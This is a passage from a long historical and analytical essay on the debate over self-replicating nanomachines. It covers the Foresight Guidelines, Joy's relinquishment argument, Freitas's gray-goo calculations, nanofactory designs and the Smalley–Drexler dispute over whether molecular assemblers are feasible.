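The guidelines also suggested termination dates, after which a device shuts down. These would deal with machines that people forget or fail to collect, but they do little to slow a replicator if each copy gets a new date. Suppose a machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds, as in Drexler's calculation, and shuts down one day after it was made. It can make 86 copies in that time, and each copy also has a full day, so the population grows almost as fast as it would with no limit. Termination dates stop this growth only if all descendants inherit the same date. The machines could also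 count generations and stop at a limit, as Reynolds suggested. But a clock or counter can fail, and a machine may pass the fault on to its copies.

Audit trails are records that replicating systems would have to generate as they work. They would help investigators trace a leak to its source, and the prospect of being traced might make operators more careful. They cannot stop a leak that is under way, and somebody building a weapon would leave them out. The Foresight Guidelines also recommend that designers route control signals throughout a device, so that a piece that broke off or was removed could not work alone.

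The Guidelines list most of these safeguards as examples of what a designer "should" include, so a designer could use only one or two and still claim to comply.

### One replicator under the rules

The assembler that Robert Freitas and Merkle describe in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* shows how the rules would work together. It floats in a tank of solvent and builds with carbon taken from dissolved acetylene. Its hull is solid diamond, ten nanometres thick. A piston in the hull responds to pressure pulses of one to three atmospheres, which supply power and instructions. To make the tool tips for a copy, the machine needs 30 silicon atoms and 30 tin atoms, which come from vitamin molecules in the solvent at a few parts per billion. Making one copy takes a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

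If a pipe broke and a billion of these machines washed into a river, their arms would not move, because no pulses would reach them. Even if waves pushed some of the pistons, random pushes would not add up to a building sequence, and the river would contain no vitamin and almost no acetylene. The machines carry no blueprint that could mutate. Investigators could learn from the computer's log what the tank had been making. The spill would leave some very fine diamond grit, which might be a nuisance, since the Foresight Guidelines warned that diamond-like products might not break down easily in nature.

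If the company next wanted machines that can work far from any transmitter, it could give each one a computer, a memory tape and the ability to live on natural sugars. The design would still comply with the main rule, because the machines could not copy themselves without the vitamin. But only that requirement would now keep an escaped machine from multiplying. Encryption would be there to prevent the machine from evolving around the requirement, and a termination date might serve as a backup. A company could therefore follow the rules of 2000 and still build something close to the dynamite with a safety catch that Drexler and his co-authors had warned about in 1991.

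Finally, an employee might steal a vial of the original machines, the control program and the formula for the vitamin. The thief could then supply everything the machines need in a private tank. The built-in safeguards would all work as intended but would not stop the thief. The thief could also try to have the machines build a successor without safeguards, although somebody would have to design it first. Only the rules governing people would still apply. Developers should keep their designs secure and, whenever possible, distribute the technology only to responsible people who have agreed to the Guidelines. Anyone who misuses it should face legal liability and, where appropriate, prosecution.

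Reynolds thought that built-in safety would probably prevent accidents, but that it would help against abuse without preventing it, and he considered abuse the real problem. Drexler had said much the same since 1986. Most of the detailed engineering in the Guidelines therefore addresses accidents, which worried both men less. This may have been hard to avoid, because engineers cannot control what a buyer intends to do with a machine.

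### From rules to scorecards

Jacobstein rewrote the Guidelines in 2004 as three scorecards, for professionals, industry and governments. He had noticed that companies and agencies were using similar self-assessments in their quality programs. In version 4, users score themselves from zero to five on each item, for a maximum of 40 on each of the professional and industry cards and 55 on the government card.

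Adding up points is a poor way to score safety rules, because a company that lets its replicators evolve, and so scores zero on that item, can still get 35 out of 40 if it does everything else well. In a July 2005 lecture, the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt raised the simpler objection that the cards give no guidance on what to do with a score.

The larger change in version 4 was its position that molecular manufacturing does not require self-replicating assemblers. Jacobstein adopted this view from a 2004 paper in which Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that factories of fixed machines could do the job. A machine removed from such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb removed from its socket. In 2000 the drafters had set conditions for building replicators safely. Under version 4, professionals and companies should instead design manufacturing systems that do not use them.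 Version 4 kept the old safeguards for self-replicating machines "(if any)".

This change exposed a problem with the definition of a replicator. Version 4 defines a replicator as a device that contains both the machinery and the instructions to copy itself, and treats every other machine as non-self-replicating. Under this definition a broadcast assembler is not a replicator, even though a tank of them could multiply a billionfold on outside instructions. Yet the industry card lists dependence on outside information as one way to make a replicator safe, which contradicts the definition. Version 6, Jacobstein's (2006) *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, fixed this by applying the definition only to "autonomous replicators" and discussing non-autonomous ones separately.

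Jacobstein also separated ordinary nanoscale materials from molecular manufacturing more sharply than the drafters had in 2000. The new title refers to nanotechnology in general, and he discussed nanoparticles that people might inhale or absorb through the skin, which he expected existing kinds of health regulation to cover. He wrote that the main danger of factories lay in their products, such as tiny security devices or large quantities of cheap conventional weapons. He thought non-autonomous replicators might be useful in medicine and environmental monitoring, and he treated each of the 137 design properties that Freitas and Merkle had catalogued as a possible point of control.

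He was also more open about the limits of such controls, accepting that a sophisticated and determined opponent could get around most of them. He concluded that the world might need an "immune system" to detect and disable hostile replicators. This was Drexler's active shield, with the added worry that an attacker might reprogram it to attack what it was supposed to protect, as in an autoimmune disease.

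Rothblatt thought the emphasis was still wrong. In the 2005 lecture, Rothblatt estimated that nearly half of the Guidelines dealt with self-replication, which the Guidelines themselves treated as unnecessary and therefore unlikely. The emphasis is defensible, because a rule against something nobody needs imposes little burden and guards against enormous harm. But it left the likelier dangers thinly covered. A factory that made cheap missiles without any replicators would satisfy most of the industry card in version 4, and the government card addresses such a factory mainly through general items on misuse and an exception for systems that "pose a specific risk".

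Rothblatt preferred licensing to prohibition and proposed an international body, created by treaty, with exclusive rights to produce self-replicating systems. Member states would prosecute anyone who broke the monopoly and screen customers for signs of misuse. According to Lewis, the inventor Ray Kurzweil added that any immune system against hostile replicators would have to replicate too. If so, a strict ban on autonomous replicators might also prohibit the defence against them. In version 6, Jacobstein suggested that safely designed non-autonomous replicators could provide that defence. But an enemy's autonomous machines would not have to wait for instructions, and he did not show that the defenders could keep up.

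### The argument against a ban

In 2000 the drafters rejected a ban, arguing that a perfectly effective one could remove the risks of molecular manufacturing, but one that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it. Reynolds repeated the argument in 2003 with a figure of 99.999 per cent, and added that such a ban would give rogue states a monopoly on a powerful technology while everybody else lacked countermeasures.

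The percentage makes the argument look more exact than it is. If a ban stops 9,999 researchers out of 10,000, the remaining one will not progress as fast as the whole field would have. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), the press release for version 3.7, put full development decades away even with scientists working openly. A small group without journals, suppliers or trained recruits would presumably need much longer. An imperfect ban could therefore delay development considerably, unless the evader is a large state with its own scientists and money.

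In version 6, Jacobstein tested the argument against two treaties. He wrote that countries had violated the biological weapons ban on a massive scale almost from the start, while cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons had been partly effective for decades, although nuclear raw materials were scarce. The best-known violator of the biological treaty was the Soviet Union, which had helped negotiate it, and the treaty had no inspection system. The Soviet case is good evidence against trusting a ban that nobody verifies, but weak evidence about a tiny fringe of evaders.

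The history of biological weapons counts against the argument in another way. Reynolds himself took comfort that many countries had possessed them for decades without making significant military use of them. The 2000 Foresight Guidelines suggested that moral repugnance might have held back their development and use. If repugnance restrains people even when a weapon is easy to make, a ban that helps establish it may be worth having even if some people violate the ban.

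Reynolds's two stronger objections were that a ban would be hard to verify and hard to define. Drexler had raised both in 1986. On verification, Reynolds added that the scanning probe microscopes used in the research were cheap and often homemade. He granted that telltale equipment would appear as the research matured, but thought a ban would come too late by then. This is less obvious than he suggested, since the research would also become dangerous at that stage.

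The problem of definition is harder to answer. Reynolds thought a ban on assemblers alone would only drive the last steps underground, while one broad enough to cover the preparatory research would also cover chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology. *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* reports that the International Organization for Standardization had worked for three years without ratifying a definition even of "nanotechnology".

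Reynolds also opposed confining the research to secret military programs. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1953 a scientist who had left the weapons program asked the government for a safe, because his private calculations were probably secret. Officials realized that, without a security clearance, it was illegal for him to have made the calculations or to look at them. Reynolds expected worse problems of this kind in nanotechnology, where many more people had the relevant knowledge.

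The main problem with the 99.99 per cent argument is that it also applies to voluntary guidelines. If 99.99 per cent of developers follow them, the remaining 0.01 per cent can still build whatever they like. Foresight's approach is better than a ban only because those who follow the guidelines also have the technology and can use it to build defences. The choice therefore depends on whether defenders with a head start can stop a replicator that someone else has released. If they can, guidelines combined with open research look sensible; otherwise, a delay may be the most anyone can achieve, and even a ban that some developers evade might provide one.

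### Who adopted the Guidelines

Foresight wanted organizations that sponsored molecular manufacturing research to endorse and adopt its guidelines. Zyvex, the company founded to build Drexler's assembler, became the first corporate supporter in June 2000. Its head, James Von Ehr, said that funding agencies, "even military ones", should require a pledge of adherence before paying for advanced work. The endorsement appears to have been sincere, but it is weak evidence of wider acceptance because Merkle and Freitas, who had helped with the guidelines, worked for Zyvex, and Von Ehr had helped to pay for Foresight's Grand Prize.

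Zyvex also gave up very little, because it could support the rules without changing its plans. Its proposed method, exponential assembly, used tiny robotic arms to assemble more robotic arms. The parts would be made by lithography, the process used to print computer chips, and power and control signals would come from outside. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that the system already had both a vitamin, meaning a part it could not make itself, and broadcast instructions.

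*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that Dyson thought the Guidelines "a bit too cautious" but added that people could relax them as they gained experience, as biologists had done. Dyson took the danger seriously. In a 1972 lecture, he had warned that self-reproducing machines, used unwisely, offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". Freitas and Merkle also noted that Foresight's rules seemed considerably stricter than the statement of principles signed by leading companies engineering biological replicators. Those companies already had organisms in their laboratories, so strict rules would have restricted their existing work.

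Jacobstein used the Guidelines in seminars at the Aspen Institute from 2000 to 2003 and discussed them at a National Academy of Sciences workshop in 2005. The Guidelines were also used in drafting an amendment to a 2003 nanotechnology bill. Christine Peterson announced version 6 on 6 April 2006, in time for a colleague to present it that morning at a Senate committee's meeting on nanotechnology.

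In that version Jacobstein claimed success in starting a useful discussion among researchers, policymakers and the public, but wrote that explicit talk of long-term risks and possible regulation of industry had "made acceptance difficult". This was likely because a company that sold nanotubes or coatings in 2006 had no replicators to make safe, and signing a document about replicators would have linked its products with gray goo in the public mind. Von Ehr's proposed pledge could have given the rules some of the force that NIH grants had given the biologists' rules, but only if the agencies were funding molecular manufacturing.

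## The gray goo alarm and the answers to it, 2000 to 2004

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had admired Drexler's ideas for years before he warned against them. He read *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s and spoke at Foresight's first conference in 1989, but physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology would not work any time soon. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in Wired, Joy (2000) explained what had changed his mind. In 1998 Ray Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or merge with them. The next summer, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits built from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread Drexler, realized how little he had remembered of the long section on dangers, and found some of the proposed safeguards naive.

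Hasslacher's news was weak evidence about assemblers, because a molecular circuit can compute but cannot build anything. Joy still thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". It had not happened by the end of 2020.

### Joy's case for giving up research

Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one self-copying machine can become many, so the harm can go far beyond what its maker did or intended. He told the interviewer Casey Walker that a nation, a company or a single person could start a disaster, with good or bad intentions. He had seen runaway copying in his 25 years of work on computer networks, where at worst it disabled a machine or a network. With the new technologies, it could happen in the physical world.

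Joy also worried that individuals would need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological weapons programs had tended to need large facilities. For molecular manufacturing, knowledge would be enough only once somebody has built assemblers and other people can get them.

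Joy rejected Drexler's active shield because he thought nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He saw only one realistic alternative, "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. The United States had reasoned that such weapons took enormous effort to create but rogue nations or terrorists could then copy them easily.

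He accepted that relinquishment would be harder to verify for technologies with ordinary commercial uses. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but on a far larger scale, new legal protection for the trade secrets that companies would have to reveal, and a code of ethics that would commit scientists to reporting violations even if doing so would seriously harm them.

The American renunciation of biological weapons is a less encouraging precedent than Joy made it sound, because the Soviet Union violated the biological weapons treaty. The United States had also given up only a weapon, whereas Joy was asking companies to give up research that might cure diseases. He never specified which research should stop, so his proposal was hard to assess and critics could easily caricature it.

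Joy's warning made news because of his position in the industry. Markoff (2000) introduced him as "an unlikely prophet" who had departed from the industry's habitual optimism.

### Replies from the Foresight circle

Joy and Ralph Merkle took part in a symposium at Stanford on 1 April 2000. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organized it to ask whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Christine Peterson's notice of the event, which Engelbart (2000) forwarded in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, also listed Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

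Merkle's answer to the fear of runaway machines was his broadcast architecture. Mike Linksvayer, quoted in Brown's *RE: Hofstadter Symposium* (2000), was new to the idea and doubted that it would make the machines controllable. He suspected that if they accepted broadcast instructions and had security bugs, somebody could send them bad instructions. He called this only an intuition, but it is sound, because the machines would need a reliable way to tell which signals to obey.

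Merkle also argued that relinquishment could not work. The Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* quotes him making the same 99.99 per cent argument against an imperfect ban as the Foresight Guidelines. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, reprinted a historical example from Glenn Reynolds. In 1875 Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets, and Reynolds claimed that this was why German missiles later fell on London rather than British ones on Germany. The example proves little, because the law came nearly seventy years before the missiles, and the German army, not private experimenters, paid for developing the V-2.

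Others were less patient with Joy. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), accused him of ignoring people who had studied these questions for years. Kurzweil, in *Promise and Peril* (2000), considered the technologies inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and oversight. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, from outside the Foresight circle, objected in *The Invisible Future* that Joy had left society out of his account. They did not dismiss him as an enemy of technology, and pointed out that Einstein and Oppenheimer had also warned about nuclear physics.

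Merkle refused to calm people by telling them that replicators were impossible. He wrote that bad arguments to that effect do "little to reassure anyone", in a commentary that Butler (2001) passed on in *Repost from Foresight re nt hazards*. His honesty left Foresight with the difficult task of persuading the public that gray goo was possible enough to need rules but too remote to justify stopping the research.

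Joy and Foresight's supporters were closer than their argument suggested. An essay in *Communications of the ACM* endorsed "relinquishment at the right level", citing the Foresight rule against machines that can copy themselves in nature. Joy wanted people to give up some knowledge, while Foresight's supporters wanted them to give up one kind of machine. Joy attended Foresight's gathering that spring, and the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) pictures him with Drexler and Merkle.

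### How fast replicators could eat the biosphere

Freitas (2000) was the first to check Drexler's claim that replicators might reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He did so in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, within weeks of Joy's essay. Ecophagy means eating the environment, and biovorous means eating living things. Freitas thanked several readers for their comments, including Chris Phoenix and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute that year. In *thinking about nanotech accidents*, the Foresight Institute asked people coming to its gathering to read the paper first.

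Freitas concentrated on living matter because it would supply the machines with both carbon and energy, and ordinary rock contains little of either. All the living matter on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, and about 23 per cent of that is carbon. He estimated that the smallest machine able to use this matter to copy itself would contain some 70 million atoms and might make a copy in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, one such machine could turn all the carbon in the biosphere into copies of itself in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

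The machines would first have to reach their food. Drifting on the wind at ten metres per second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point, but only 40 minutes if somebody released them at a million evenly spaced sites. Distance would therefore hinder the spread from a laboratory accident much more than from a well-prepared attack.

Heat is a more general limit. Building a kilogram of machinery uses energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Following Drexler, Freitas assumed 100 megajoules per kilogram. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by radiating it into space, which it does faster as it warms. If the machines produce an amount of heat *E*, the shortest time in which they can do so without pushing the surface above a temperature *T* is

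*t* = *E* / (4π*R*²εσ*T*⁴ − *P*),

where *R* is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well its surface radiates, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and *P* is the heat arriving from the Sun. In this simple model the Earth is in balance at 281 kelvin, or 8 °C. At four degrees warmer, it radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the Sun. Freitas's figures imply that the machines would produce about 5 × 10²³ joules, which is 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter. Dividing the heat by the extra radiation gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, and this is the source of his best-known result, that gray goo would need about 20 months to finish if it warmed the Earth by only four degrees.

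Faster replicators would make the planet hotter and easier to see from orbit. Above the boiling point of water, they would also cook their own food. Freitas's minimum times, rounded, show how much depends on the energy assumption:

| Energy used per kilogram | Earth warms by about 4 °C | Surface reaches 100 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 19 months | 12 days |
| 10 megajoules | 2 months | 28 hours |
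| 1 megajoule | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 megajoule | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

Drexler had suggested that 0.1 megajoule might be possible in theory, if every construction step were almost perfectly reversible. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that came close. He noted that living things, even after eons of evolution, use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon, and that a machine able to digest every kind of plant and animal would have to be complicated and would probably waste energy. This is a good argument about early machines, but a weaker one about what a skilled attacker could build after decades of improvement.

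The figure of 20 months also conflicts with Freitas's own numbers. He calculated elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, only a fifth of the heat that his result requires, so machines that lived on biomass alone would run out of fuel before they produced that much. The Earth could radiate 10²³ joules in about four months at the same temperature, so four months is a better estimate. That would still leave time to respond, and most of the biosphere would be intact when the alarm was raised. In one of Freitas's examples, heat begins to slow the machines when they have converted only 0.001 per cent of the biosphere.

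### Dust, attackers and the watch for both

The heat limit does not protect against machines that run on sunlight, because the Earth absorbs that energy anyway. Freitas called this possibility "gray dust". The machines would float in the air, take their carbon from carbon dioxide and multiply until they blocked out the Sun. He calculated that a single machine could fill the sky in two days. Instruments that detect a one per cent dimming of sunlight would give only about three and a half hours' warning. Better dust monitors might detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, which would give about 14 hours at the same growth rate.

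As a defence, he proposed a net of carbon nanotubes covering the planet. Small flying robots, which could not copy themselves, would carry it up in pieces from a million sites, 88 kilograms at each, and sweep the atmosphere in about 24 hours. That is longer than either warning, but the dust would stop multiplying exponentially once it began to shade itself, so the robots could catch up. Somebody would have to build the robots and place them around the world before the dust appeared.

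An attacker who wanted to kill living things rather than consume them would be harder to stop. The machines could multiply quietly to some critical number, then stop copying themselves and attack all at once. Defenders would have several advantages while the machines were multiplying, partly because disabling a complex machine is generally easier than building one. Once the attack began, only advance preparation would keep its full value. To show how much surveillance defense might require, Freitas described 10²¹ microscopic robots that would inspect every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year.

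His more modest immediate recommendations were satellite monitoring of the Earth's surface for unexplained infrared hot spots and a long-term research program on defences. Direct sampling of land, sea and air would follow as the technology advanced. He also called for an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological machines that forage and copy themselves, but not on simulating them in software.

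Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would detect every kind of ecophagy he had examined early enough for defenders to act. His calculations support the claim about detection much better than the claim that defenders could act in time. Spotting a hot spot on a satellite image helps only if somebody already has machines that can stop the replicators, and he assumed that the defenders' technology would be as sophisticated as the attacker's. If the first dangerous replicator came before the first good defence, people might detect it but be unable to stop it.

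In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Hal Finney, a programmer who followed the subject closely, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate full of generalities, but raised several concerns. A subscriber to the same mailing list objected more broadly in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, arguing that the first nanotechnological weapons would be things like diamond jet fighters and mass-produced nuclear missiles, and that the world would have to survive those before worrying about gray goo. Freitas could therefore be right in every detail without having found a safe path to the technology. Joy disliked the defences themselves, and in 2000 called a shield against ecophagy "outlandishly dangerous".

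### A factory with nothing to escape

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a short 2004 paper in the journal Nanotechnology, Phoenix and Drexler tried to remove the source of the gray goo problem. Exponential manufacturing means repeatedly doubling production capacity. Early writers, including Drexler, had imagined each tiny machine copying itself, as bacteria do. Phoenix and Drexler argued that whole factories could do the doubling instead, without containing any machine that could copy itself.

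Freitas quotes CRN's list of the abilities a free-living replicator would need. It would have to move around, protect itself with a shell against chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry a complete set of blueprints and a computer to read them, break down whatever it found into usable raw material, and build things. A fabricator in a nanofactory has only the last of these abilities. Engineers would have to add the others on purpose, at considerable expense, and fit them all into one tiny package.

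CRN's conclusion that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk of creating gray goo by accident" is too strong. Somebody might build free-roaming machines for an ordinary purpose, such as cleaning up pollution, and make them self-replicating for convenience. Phoenix and Drexler, more carefully, thought such devices were possible, though difficult to build and with few advantages, and wrote that governments could and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

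Phoenix and Drexler gave more weight to weapons than to gray goo. An army would gain little from a device that consumed its own country as readily as the enemy's, but a great deal from a factory that could cheaply make missiles, aircraft and more factories. Such weapons would also be easier to build than gray goo and much more likely to attract funding, so they wanted people to consider the danger in the context of military competition and arms control. CRN's plan for controlling nanofactories followed from the same concern.

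This mostly returned to Drexler's 1986 ranking, which put deliberate abuse above accidents as a danger, but the design had changed. In *Engines of Creation*, the useful machine and the dangerous one were closely related. With a nanofactory, a manufacturer can make all the useful products without ever building the dangerous machine.

Freitas added that a machine can be undesirable and unnecessary and still get built. He compared the regulation he wanted to the rules for fireworks and explosives, under which anyone can buy a highway flare but only a few countries can have nuclear warheads. He expected a few criminals or rogue states to ignore any ban, and wanted monitoring and defences ready for them. By then Joy had moved closer to this view. In late 2003 he told Wired that the technologies would not stop themselves and that people should do what they could "to give the good guys a head start".

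### *Prey*, the ETC Group and the public

By 2004 fiction had brought gray goo to a much larger audience than any journal could. In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), a company accidentally releases swarms of tiny machines that evolve and turn on people. The machines evolve by accident, which Drexler had thought an engineer would struggle to achieve on purpose. Reynolds noted that Freeman Dyson reviewed the novel skeptically in 2003, under the title "The Future Needs Us!" In *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, Khushf (2004) noted that the novel's company, Xymos, closely resembled Zyvex. He also cited *Agent Cody Banks*, a film in which a young spy has to stop a megalomaniac from unleashing self-replicating nanobots.

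Khushf expected such stories to lead the public to think of nanotechnology in Drexler's terms. His evidence was the stories, not surveys, so it is a better guide to what people watched and read than to what they believed.

Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One was the ETC Group, an environmental organization that had helped keep genetically modified organisms out of Europe. It took Drexler's picture of the technology seriously but, unlike him, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. That moratorium would have stopped work on coatings and sunscreens, which had nothing to do with replicators. Greenpeace was much more doubtful that assemblers would ever exist.

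*Safe Exponential Manufacturing* could have answered this fear more effectively if it had come earlier. Drexler had described a factory of fixed machines in *Nanosystems* in 1992, so most of the argument had been available for twelve years. But at the height of the alarm in 2000, the Foresight circle was publishing rules for replicators and calculations about them. These were reasonable responses to Joy, but they kept attention on replicators, which their own engineers considered unnecessary. By 2004 the chemist Richard Smalley had also been using the fear against Drexler for several years.

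Journalists reported the paper as a retreat. The BBC's headline was "Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'", and the website Nanotechweb announced that Drexler had called the fears obsolete. Neither headline mentioned the arms race that Phoenix and Drexler considered the greater danger. According to *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* in The New Atlantis, a broad consensus seemed to be forming on only one issue, the need to investigate whether nanoparticles harm health and the environment.

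## Congress, the chemists and the question of feasibility, 2000 to 2007

By 2003, nanoparticles were in shops and laboratories, and the US government was paying for much of the research. The budget request for the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) rose from $464 million for fiscal year 2001 to $849 million for 2004, according to the House Committee on Science's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), its report on a bill to put the program into law. Molecular manufacturing had no federal project of its own. Foresight wanted one, but few officials would fund a technology that prominent chemists called impossible, or prepare for its dangers.

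### A definition by size

At a 2005 workshop summarized in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), Barbara Karn of the Environmental Protection Agency explained the NNI's definition of nanotechnology. It includes a size range of 1 to 100 nanometres, materials whose properties change because of their size, and the ability to build new structures from clusters of atoms and molecules. Karn said the ultimate goal was the ability to "assemble essentially anything from scratch", which is close to what Drexler wanted.

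Scientists did not have to work toward that goal to qualify for the money. Research on clusters of gold atoms qualified because the clusters are small enough and behave differently from a gold bar, and a laboratory could publish results about them before a grant ran out. An assembler would also have qualified, but nobody had the tools to start building one. A program that rewards results will therefore mostly fund materials and devices, even if nobody sets out to exclude anything else.

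The planners' more specific aims were consistent with this. The White House chapter *Synthesis, Assembly, and Processing of Nanostructures* described precise control of the structures' size and shape as a goal. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University who directed a federally funded centre on nanotechnology and the environment, told Congress in 2003 that none of the NNI's technical challenges involved self-replicating machines.

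### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, also of Rice, was the best-known critic of the assembler. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a hollow cage of 60 carbon atoms. He campaigned for nanotechnology as an answer to energy and health problems, and had founded a company to commercialize carbon nanotubes. In "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots" (Scientific American, September 2001), he argued that Drexler's machine could never exist.

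Smalley began with what an assembler could do if it worked. A single machine placing a billion atoms per second would need about 19 million years to make a mole of material, the chemist's standard quantity of 6 × 10²³ particles. But a machine made of a billion atoms could copy itself every second. After a minute there would be about 10¹⁸ machines, which together could produce a mole in roughly half a millisecond.

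Drexler, Robert Freitas, Ralph Merkle, J. Storrs Hall and others replied later that year through the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. They pointed out that *Nanosystems* had assumed a million operations per second, a thousandth of Smalley's figure, and that a diamond-like machine running at his speed would overheat and decompose within milliseconds. Smalley had evidently not checked the proposal he criticized, but his mistake did not affect whether an assembler could work.

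Smalley's main argument was that an assembler would not have enough room to control a reaction. Because the bonds around a reaction site all affect one another, he thought the assembler would need a separate manipulator for each of the five to fifteen atoms nearby. The manipulators would themselves be made of atoms, and that many would not fit in a space about a nanometre across. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem.

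Drexler and his co-authors answered that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a surface can hold one still while a single arm brings up the other. They added that the product can be atomically precise even if nobody controls every detail of the reaction. They cited work with scanning tunnelling microscopes, whose tips can push and bond individual molecules. The National Research Council later cited an experiment from 2000 in which Hla and colleagues used such a tip to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. One slow reaction on a metal surface is far less than a factory would require, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that mechanical control of chemistry needs many fingers.

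Smalley also objected that the fingers would be sticky. The atoms of the manipulator would bond to the atom they were carrying, so it would "often be impossible" to let go in the right place. His opponents agreed that this would happen in some reactions. A designer would have to choose a tip that holds its load less tightly than the workpiece does, so that the load stays behind when the arm withdraws. By writing "often", Smalley conceded that such combinations may exist, yet he concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world".

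Drexler's side also had a working example in the ribosome, which joins amino acids into proteins in a programmed order. If fat and sticky fingers were fundamental obstacles, they should have stopped the ribosome too. The example refutes the general claim that no molecular machine can build things under programmed control. It does not show that a dry machine can build with diamond, since the ribosome makes only one kind of chain and works in water.

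### Enzymes, water and frightened children

Smalley did not reply for two years. Drexler sent him open letters in April and July 2003, accusing him of attacking "Smalley fingers" that no one had proposed and of confusing public discussion of genuine long-term security concerns. The magazine Chemical & Engineering News published their last exchange on 1 December 2003.

Smalley opened by apologizing for any offence and said that *Engines of Creation* had first interested him in nanotechnology. He agreed that the manipulator fingers he had described could not work, but thought that placing larger building blocks would run into the same difficulty, since each block also has many atoms to control. He accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would repair them. He argued that enzymes work in water,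 and that living things that depend on them cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. An assembler with enzyme-like tools, in his view, could make only the "meat and bone of biology".

This was a better argument than the one about fingers, because Smalley was asking Drexler to specify what chemistry he would use. Its premise about water was too strong, though. The National Research Council described a photosynthetic protein complex that works in an electrically charged boundary region rather than in water, and enzymes that work at temperatures and pressures far outside the normal range for life. But none of these enzymes makes diamond, and Smalley could fairly ask for one that did.

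Drexler replied that his proposal was mechanical and used neither enzymes nor a solvent. Machines working in solution might build the first crude tools, which could then build better ones. In a mechanical system, molecules meet only where the machine brings them together, which prevents most unwanted reactions. For "suitably chosen reactants", he wrote, theory predicts a million steps per second with the reliability of a computer's digital switches.

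The reliability depends on how much more easily the right reaction happens than a wrong one. If the wrong reaction has to cross an energy barrier higher by Δ*E*, it occurs less often by a factor of roughly

exp(−Δ*E* / *kT*),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, a difference of half an electronvolt, which is modest compared with the strength of a chemical bond, gives about four errors in a billion steps. A difference of a tenth of an electronvolt gives about two errors in a hundred, which would ruin any complicated product. So the dispute came down to how many reactions have a large enough gap, and whether there are enough of them to build a machine.

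Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would usually give the wrong product, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. He accused Drexler of living in "a pretend world where atoms go where you want". He never showed that a particular reaction from *Nanosystems* would fail. He could also have examined Charles Musgrave's prize-winning model of a hydrogen abstraction tool.

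Drexler did not list a set of reactions that could build a complete assembler, including its own tool tips, or explain how to make the first one. He wrote that the analysis in *Nanosystems* had withstood a decade of scrutiny, but this counts for less because most chemists had ignored it rather than tried to refute it. Smalley had still taken on the harder claim, since he had to show that no adequate set of reactions existed, while Drexler needed only a modest set of reliable ones. However, a funding agency could decline to pay for the work without believing it was impossible.

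Smalley ended by describing essays by Houston-area pupils, which he had read before giving a talk to about 700 of them. Nearly half of the pupils whose essays he read thought self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he promised that no such monster would ever exist.

The essays show that the idea had spread, but not whether assemblers are chemically possible. If they are, the children had some reason to worry and Smalley was wrong to reassure them. His complaint explains why the argument became so bitter. Smalley thought that talk of gray goo endangered support for useful research, while Drexler thought that denying the possibility left the world unprepared for weapons. Smalley died of leukemia in October 2005, before either had persuaded the other.

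### Peterson's request

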